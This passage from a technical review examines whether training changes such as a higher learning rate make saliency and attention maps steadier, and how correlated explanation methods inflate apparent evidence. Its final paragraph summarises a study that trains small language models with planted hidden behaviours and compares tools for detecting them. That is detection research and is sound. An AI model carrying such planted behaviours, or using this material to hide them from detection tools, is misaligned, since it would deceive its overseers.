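| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

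The high learning rate did almost as well as the input-gradient penalty on accuracy and slightly better on sensitivity. The penalty also made training about four times slower. Transformers become unstable at high learning rates, so Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 for most of the ViT-B/16 but only to 0.01 for its final classifier. They stopped training at the same training loss in each regime, so the results can't be explained by how closely each model fit the training data.

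The baseline makes the gain look larger than many users would see. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the ordinary learning rate low enough for every regime to train without diverging. Since the higher rate also gave better accuracy, someone who had tuned the rate for accuracy might already have most of the benefit. All the alternatives used the low rate, so the table doesn't show how well they would do at a higher one. Very high rates didn't help on the ResNet-50, where average sensitivity rose again at the top of the range, shortly before training broke down.

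### Six gradient-based methods

The six methods include DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference image, and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients backward through the network. Grad-CAM is the only one outside the input-gradient family. The table compares low and high learning rates on the ResNet-50 for both the deliberate search and random changes to the image.

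| Saliency method | Deliberate change | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.23 → 0.15 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.07 → 0.11 |

All six methods, including Grad-CAM, improved in the deliberate search, but Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation got worse with random changes. So the evidence that the gain extends beyond input-gradient methods depends on which kind of change the user cares about.

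The two columns are also hard to reconcile. At the low learning rate, input times gradient scored 0.12 in the search for the worst change and 0.25 for random changes. The worst change can't have a smaller effect than the average change of the same size, so either the random changes were larger or the search failed to find the worst one. If the search failed, some of the low scores in the first column may mean that the map was hard to attack rather than stable.

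The other regimes had less uniform effects on the ResNet-50. The input-gradient penalty improved all six methods in the deliberate search. Adversarial training improved five, which agrees with the gain in input stability that Bhusal and colleagues found. It left guided backpropagation unchanged at 0.03. Sharpness-aware minimisation halved the plain gradient's sensitivity but raised that of integrated gradients from 0.10 to 0.16.

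On the ViT-B/16, the high learning rate lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.07 in the deliberate search. With random changes, it lowered the scores of the plain gradient, input times gradient and guided backpropagation from 0.05 to 0.01. The other three methods scored 0.01 or less at both rates, so their scores could hardly fall further.

The pattern had more exceptions on smaller images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered Grad-CAM's score from 0.27 to 0.08 but raised DeepLIFT's from 0.06 to 0.13 and integrated gradients' from 0.11 to 0.14. On STL-10, a dataset with few training images, a small transformer's Grad-CAM score rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of data, but the experiment was also a weak test of their idea, because the learning rate for most of the network only doubled.

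### How softmax attention escapes the benefit

In a transformer, each token (a word or image patch) computes a score for every token from two sets of weights, called queries and keys. Softmax converts these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The entropy of the attention weights $A_j$ measures how widely they spread:

$$\text{Ent}(A) = -\sum_j A_j \log A_j$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, and token 1's score exceeds token 2's by $ku$, where $u$ depends on the image and $k$ on the size of the query and key weights. Softmax then gives token 1 a weight of $\sigma(ku)$. The table shows what happens when a change to the image moves $u$ from 0.5 to −0.5.

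| $k$ | Attention before | Attention after | Entropy (maximum 0.69) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.38, 0.62) | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 6 | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.19 | 1.34 |

The same change to the image changes the attention map much more when the query and key weights are large. If the attention entropy could never fall below 0.66, attention would always be spread almost evenly, and no change to the image could change it much.

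Mehrpanah and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 2: the lower the entropy an attention layer can reach, the further an attack can move its map. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues had already proved in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) that the lowest reachable entropy falls exponentially as the query and key weights grow. When they doubled the default learning rate of a carefully tuned vision transformer, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. In an experiment in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly prevented such a collapse.

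A high learning rate thus makes the output respond more smoothly to the image, which stabilizes gradient maps. But it also lets attention concentrate on fewer patches, so attention maps can change more.

Low entropy permits large changes but doesn't cause them. For example, if $k$ is 6 and $u$ moves from 2 to 1, token 1 keeps more than 99% of the attention throughout. The proof shows only that the largest *possible* distance between two maps grows as the minimum entropy falls. Only measurement can show whether a particular network's maps become less steady.

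### Five attention-based methods

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the attention weights of the final layer, their average over all layers, attention rollout, and attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes between layers. The fifth method combines attention weights with gradients. The table shows sensitivity on ImageNette at low and high learning rates, for softmax attention and for the kernel attention described below. (One label calls the softmax network ViT-Tiny, but the caption gives ViT-B/16 for both.)

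| Attention method | Softmax attention | Kernel attention |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| Combined with gradients | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 1.01 |

With softmax attention, none of the attention-map methods improved at the high learning rate. Rollout's sensitivity nearly tripled and flow's doubled, although the plain gradient became steadier on the same architecture. Someone who tested the high learning rate only on gradient maps would recommend it to rollout users, even though it makes rollout maps worse by this measure.

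The input-gradient penalty was similarly harmful, raising the rollout score to 0.30 and the flow score to 0.40. Adversarial training instead lowered four of the five scores slightly, for instance from 0.12 to 0.10 for rollout, and left the fifth unchanged. Gains in gradient stability can therefore carry over to softmax attention, at least on a small scale.

The steadiness of the ordinary network's attention maps is not much of an advantage, because it came partly from the maps being almost uniform. Their average entropy was 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, about the same as if attention were spread evenly over 190 of the image's 196 patches. At the high learning rate, the entropy fell to 5.03, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found the maps more localised. Some of the increase in sensitivity may result from the maps distinguishing more between patches.

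The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile with the entropy explanation. The high learning rate improved three of the five softmax scores, lowering the final layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00. Average entropy was within 0.0001 of its maximum in all seven regimes, yet the final layer's sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The two networks that scored 0.00 even had the lowest entropy of the seven. These figures don't refute Proposition 2, which concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach rather than the average, but average entropy was evidently a poor guide to stability on this dataset.

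### Replacing softmax attention

To test whether softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with an unnormalised kernel attention, which applies a function $\phi$ to every entry of the queries and keys and multiplies the results, $A = \phi(Q)\phi(K)^\top$. The attention weights then no longer need to sum to 1. For $\phi$ they used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

With this change, the high learning rate improved three methods on ImageNette and left the average over layers at 0.09. The method that combines attention with gradients worsened from 0.73 to 1.01. On CIFAR-10, four methods improved and that same method worsened. On STL-10, only the final layer's map improved, and rollout's sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.61.

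Kernel attention makes the effect of raising the learning rate more favourable, but it doesn't necessarily make the maps steadier than before. On ImageNette, attention flow was the only method for which the kernel network with the high learning rate scored lower than the ordinary softmax network (0.15 against 0.19). Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernel attention as a way to test their explanation, not as a finished remedy.

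This test gives limited support to Mehrpanah and colleagues' explanation, because the result depends on the choice of $\phi$. They also tried ReLU, Softplus, the shifted exponential unit ELU+1, and cosine similarity. In all four cases, maps further from uniform were more sensitive, as with softmax. Only GELU reversed the pattern. If normalisation were the whole problem, removing it should have helped in every version. They conclude that removing it is necessary but not sufficient. The CIFAR-10 results cast doubt on whether it is necessary, since some maps became much steadier there with softmax in place. They can't yet explain why GELU and Softplus, which have similar curves, behave so differently.

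### A perfect score from a useless network

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the study's lowest sensitivity on a ResNet-50 whose ReLU units they had replaced with Softplus after training. All six gradient-based methods scored 0.00 in the deliberate search, but the network's accuracy had fallen to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

The replacement function, Softplus, is $\log(1 + e^x)$. It is smooth everywhere, but it outputs 0.69 for an input of 0, where ReLU outputs 0. The network's weights had not adapted to this difference, and the extra output accumulated over 50 layers probably outweighed the network's response to the image. A network that responds to every photograph in nearly the same way can easily have steady heat maps. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used Softplus from the start of training, accuracy was 75% and the plain gradient's sensitivity was 0.10.

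They point out this danger and report accuracy and training time alongside sensitivity. Their overall ranking guards against it less well. It adds up each regime's ranks for accuracy and sensitivity on both networks, for the computation required, and for the number of settings to tune. The regime that produced the 10% network ranks above ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimisation. Requiring a minimum accuracy to enter the ranking would prevent this.

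An accuracy threshold detects only complete failure. The nearly uniform attention maps came from a working classifier, and raising the softmax temperature, which evens out attention, could make them even more stable by removing the little information they contain. Comparing the maps of *different* photographs would help detect this problem. If they are about as similar as the maps of one photograph before and after a small change, stability is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

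### Steady maps and faithful maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured stability but not faithfulness. They ran no deletion tests, so a map that turns by 6 degrees instead of 36 could still be consistently wrong about what the network uses. Faithfulness is a particular concern for attention maps. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) notes that attention weights alone don't explain an attention layer's output, because each token's contribution also depends on the content the layer passes on from it.

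The comparison also omits perturbation methods such as LIME. Adding one would show whether a high learning rate changes how the network responds when larger parts of the image are missing, or only changes its gradients near the original image.

The significance tests compare 500 images per network, so they can't show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained. The three image collections are small, and all the networks were trained from scratch. Most users of vision transformers start from pre-trained weights, which they can't carry over if they replace softmax with kernel attention. A more useful experiment for them would be to fine-tune the same pre-trained softmax network at several learning rates and run deletion and stability tests on each version.

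## How many methods count as independent evidence

Raising the learning rate made all six gradient-based maps more stable on the ResNet-50. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the stability scores of different methods were highly correlated, so a single change in the network could have affected all six. Counting correlated improvements as independent results overstates the evidence for raising the learning rate.

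### The experiments side by side

| Training change | Saliency method used in training | Judged by | Metric | Main control or repetition | What failed to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network design (Hesse and colleagues) | None | 19 methods: input gradients, activations, perturbations | Single-deletion score | Same masked fine-tuning for every network | A few methods when the bias terms were removed |
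| Loss of the final layer (Gairola and colleagues) | None | Ten methods: input gradients, activations, perturbations | Localisation, deletion | Same frozen backbone | Input times gradient and Grad-CAM on some conventional networks; some deletion tests |
| Saliency-guided masking (tested by Hong and colleagues) | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Two deletion scores | Ordinary network only | Each score on five of eight datasets |
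| Penalties on a marked region (Friedrich and colleagues) | Input gradients, Grad-CAM and others | Four methods: input gradients, activations, perturbations | Wrong-reason score, accuracy | Counterexamples; five runs | Grad-CAM with the HINT correction |
| Expert masks on X-rays, ActDiff (Viviano and colleagues) | None | Three methods: input gradients, perturbations | Overlap with the mask, AUC | Ten networks per method | Input gradients and occlusion on pneumonia images |
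| Human cues for questions about images (Shrestha and colleagues) | Gradient of the answer | Mainly accuracy | Accuracy | Random and reversed cues | Accuracy, compared with random cues |
| Consensus training (Schwarzschild and colleagues) | Plain gradient, integrated gradients | Six methods: input gradients, perturbations | Agreement, random features in the top five | Weight decay | Five of six methods in the random-feature check on California Housing |
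| Adversarial training with smoothing (Bhusal and colleagues) | None | Two methods: input gradients | Sparsity, stability, deletion | Identical settings, other filters | Output stability for both methods on all datasets |
| Higher learning rate (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | None | Eleven methods: input gradients, activations, attention | Stability | Same training loss, kernel attention | All five attention-based methods with softmax on ImageNette |

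The decoy experiment by Friedrich and colleagues comes closest to a complete design. It tests a penalty on input gradients using held-out methods from two other families, and it includes repeated training runs and a correction that uses no saliency method. Most of the other experiments lack at least one of these features.

In the consensus experiment's random-feature check, nearly all the methods improved on two datasets and nearly all got worse on the third. Such lopsided results in opposite directions would be surprising if the methods provided independent evidence. More likely, consensus training changed each dataset's network in a different way, and most of the methods reflected the change in each network.

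### Eight methods, one kind of approximation

Many saliency methods move together because they do similar things. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple model $g$ to the network's behaviour around one input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $g$ is a linear model, and its weights are the saliency scores. The random variable $\xi$ alters the input, and its distribution $Z$ defines the neighbourhood in which $g$ approximates the network $f$. The loss $\ell$ measures the error of that approximation. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

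| Saliency method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slope |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Output |
| Input times gradient | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slope |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, mostly a few at a time | Output |
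| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with different weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Output |

C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous data, and SmoothGrad belong to different method families when classified by the signal they use, because C-LIME needs only the network's outputs and SmoothGrad needs its gradients. Yet Han and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the two converge to the same map as the number of samples grows.

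The function $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$ shows why. SmoothGrad averages the slope $2(2 + \xi)$ over noise $\xi$ with mean zero, which gives 4. C-LIME fits a straight line to the outputs $(2 + \xi)^2$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the slope of that line is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(2+\xi)^2\big]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = 4$$

Method families are only a rough guide to independence. If a training change improved both SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a table would show gains in two families, but the second gain would add almost no evidence.

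Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation don't fit this framework, so they are less obviously redundant with the other eight methods, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Identical scores on a linear model

Other methods coincide when the network itself is linear. Suppose $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so input times gradient gives feature $i$ the score $x_i w_i$. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives

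$$\phi_i = (x_i - 0)\int_0^1 w_i \, d\alpha = x_i w_i$$

Occlusion gives the same score, because setting feature $i$ to zero removes exactly $w_i x_i$ from the output.

For example, with weights (2, −1, 3), a constant of 1 and the input (1, 4, 0.5), the output is 0.5. All three methods give the scores (2, −4, 1.5). Setting the second feature to zero raises the output by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5, which matches its score of −4. LIME and KernelSHAP give the same scores if they replace missing features with zeros. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all give (2, −1, 3), so the eight methods produce only two different maps on this model.

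Han and colleagues found the same grouping in a neural network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Integrated gradients produced maps similar to those from LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, while the plain gradient's maps resembled SmoothGrad's. Grouping the methods by the signal they use would have put integrated gradients with the plain gradient.

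Image classifiers are further from linear, so the groups of methods can give different results, as they did when Nourelahi and colleagues tested adversarial training with integrated gradients and LIME. But a training change that makes a network more linear can make methods nearly redundant, even if they gave fairly independent evidence about the baseline.

### Why one method can improve and another not

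If methods describe different neighbourhoods, a lack of improvement under one method isn't necessarily evidence against the training change, because the network may have changed only in the neighbourhoods that the other methods describe.

Take a network with one input and a small ripple in its output, $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$. Its slope is $1 + 2\cos(20x)$, which swings between −1 and 3. Suppose retraining removes the ripple and leaves $f(x) = x$. These are the scores at $x = 1$:

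| Saliency method | With the ripple | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.09 | 1.00 |

The retraining greatly improved the local slope but barely changed what happens when the input is missing. Both pairs of scores are correct, but a majority vote, like the one in the study of network design, would end in a tie and hide what changed.

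Han and colleagues prove a general version of this point. When the network is too complex for the simple model to copy, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is always inaccurate in at least one other, so no method can be the best everywhere.

The metric also covers a particular neighbourhood of inputs, which affects which methods score best. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, input times gradient, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. If a training change improves only local slopes, a test that sets features to zero may miss most of the gain.

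### Counting votes

A sign test shows how much dependence matters. Suppose a training change has no real effect, so each method's score is as likely to rise as to fall. If eight scores move independently, the probability that at least seven rise is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{7} + \binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = \frac{8 + 1}{256} = \frac{9}{256} \approx 0.035$$

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so many researchers would call the improvement significant. But if the eight methods form three independent families, and the methods within each family always improve or worsen together, the probability that all three families improve by chance is $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$, or 0.125. If all eight methods moved together, the probability would be 0.5.

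Even if all four families in this report improved, the result would not reach the threshold, because the probability of that happening by chance is 1/16, or 0.0625. For the two input-gradient methods that Bhusal and colleagues used, the probability that both improve by chance is between 1/4, if the methods are independent, and 1/2, if they always improve or worsen together.

Real methods are neither independent nor identical. If any two methods' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging over $n$ methods reduces random error only as much as averaging over

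$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent methods would. With a correlation of 0.5, eight methods are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further methods can bring the total above 2. The relevant correlation is between the methods' *gains* when researchers repeat the whole experiment. An experiment with one pair of networks can't measure it.

The sign test is also valid only if researchers choose the methods before seeing the results. High scores on agreement metrics don't show that methods are independent, because methods that agree closely are more likely to be duplicates.

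A held-out family of methods is more useful for checking a particular explanation than for adding to the count of methods that improved. If a penalty on Grad-CAM also improves LIME, that one result can be more informative than gains in five methods related to Grad-CAM, though it doesn't replace a control such as random cues.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights will also have somewhat different saliency maps. If an experiment has only one network per training method, every saliency method is applied to the same pair of networks. A lucky run can raise all the scores at once, and adding saliency methods doesn't reduce this risk.

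Suppose the gain varies for two reasons. Differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and affect all saliency methods equally. Differences between saliency methods have a standard deviation of 4 points and are independent. With $S$ pairs of networks and $M$ saliency methods, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{3^2}{S} + \frac{4^2}{M}$$

| Pairs of networks (invented data) | Saliency methods | Standard deviation of the average gain |
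|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 8 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 8 | 1.9 points |

With one pair of networks, the uncertainty is at least 3 points no matter how many methods are used. Training four more pairs reduces it much more than adding methods would.

A sign test on training runs is also easier to justify, because separately trained pairs are independent. The probability that all five pairs improve by chance is 1/32, or about 0.031. This test works even with a single saliency method, but the result would apply only to that method. Evidence for an explanation-agnostic improvement needs both repeated training and different methods.

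Testing more images doesn't solve the problem, and neither does repeating only the fine-tuning, as Hesse and colleagues did. The ten networks per method in the X-ray study and the five runs in the decoy experiment are more informative.

### Methods at different layers

Comparisons between method families often also differ in the layer each method is applied to. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient methods to the pixels. Grad-CAM then explains only the short final part of the network, which is a much easier task.

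To compare methods fairly, they split the network in two, treated the first part as preprocessing, and had each method explain only the second. They moved the split through the network and scored how well each method localised on grids of four photographs. Integrated gradients and input times gradient localised poorly at the pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

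For a ResNet, this follows from the formulas. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $N$ cells and applies a linear layer with weights $w_k$. The gradient of the logit is therefore $w_k/N$ in every cell, and so is Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k$. Adding input times gradient over the feature maps gives cell $p$ the score

$$\sum_k A^k_p \, \frac{w_k}{N}$$

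which is the Grad-CAM map before it sets negative values to zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map, because this part of the network is linear. The grid score counts only positive importance, so it is essentially the same for all three. At this layer, a table with a row for each method would really contain one result three times.

Part of the difference between methods at the pixel level is also noise. On VGG-19, Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients. With a wide enough blur, these maps localised better than Grad-CAM's. The rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores rose from 0.3 to 0.78, so the two methods now mostly did well on the same grids. But on networks with batch normalisation, blurring gave no systematic improvement for input times gradient.

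The layer at which each method computes its map may also explain why adversarial training improved localisation for integrated gradients but not for Grad-CAM. On a ResNet, integrated gradients at the last convolutional layer would match Grad-CAM, so it would not have improved either. The gain must therefore come from the earlier layers, which Grad-CAM skips. The gain may still help people who need pixel-level maps, but it could not have shown up in Grad-CAM results.

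### Methods that barely react to the model

A saliency method that hardly depends on a network's weights can't show whether training improved them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for such methods by comparing heat maps before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

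The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps changed little while the upper layers were being randomised, even though the network could no longer classify anything. They mostly resembled edges in the photograph. Input times gradient can have a related problem with handwritten digits, because most pixels are zero and get a score of zero whatever the network does, so the map keeps the outline of the digit.

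A method's failure to improve can be uninformative. In the learning-rate study, guided backpropagation was the only gradient-based method that adversarial training didn't make steadier on the ResNet-50. But it was already very stable, perhaps because its maps follow edges in the picture more than the network's decision, so the result is weak evidence against adversarial training. It would also be misleading to count guided backpropagation's stability as a success.

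Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results of the randomisation checks depend partly on the task. If the object is the most prominent thing in every picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case similar maps don't show that the method ignores the network. Using artificial tasks designed to avoid this problem, they found that the methods may not be to blame for some of the failures reported in the original checks.

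Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so feature maps with large values still tend to contribute strongly to the output, and even a faithful saliency map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps can easily pass the check. Passing therefore doesn't show that a method is good, and how much its maps change isn't a sound basis for ranking it against others.

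The checks are still useful for interpreting a row that didn't improve. Researchers could add a column for a network they know is different, such as one trained to rely on a planted source tag. If a method produces the same maps for that network and the baseline, the lack of improvement in its row is very weak evidence against a subtler training change.

Some errors come from the saliency method itself, so retraining the network would not correct them. Rao and colleagues built grids in which each photograph had its own classifier, so the other photographs could not affect that classifier's logit. When the same class appeared in two corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the logit being explained. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, which discards their locations.

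### The same design outside saliency

Researchers have also trained language models to explain themselves in one style and tested them in others. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to list the most important word in a text, black it out, or change the text so that the classification would flip. They then edited the text to match each explanation and checked whether the model's answer changed. Training in one style also improved the others, but the styles are not independent. The training examples for all three started from the same influential word, which Doi and colleagues found by removing words one at a time. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, varied the training method and compared four tools for finding hidden behaviours inside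 language models. They used seven methods to train small models to show planted behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often the models showed each one. The training methods that made one behaviour easiest to find were rarely the same for another behaviour or base model. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed the results little, though they tested this for only one behaviour. Their tools also overlap, since the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which both translate a model's internal activity into words, are identical at the last layer.
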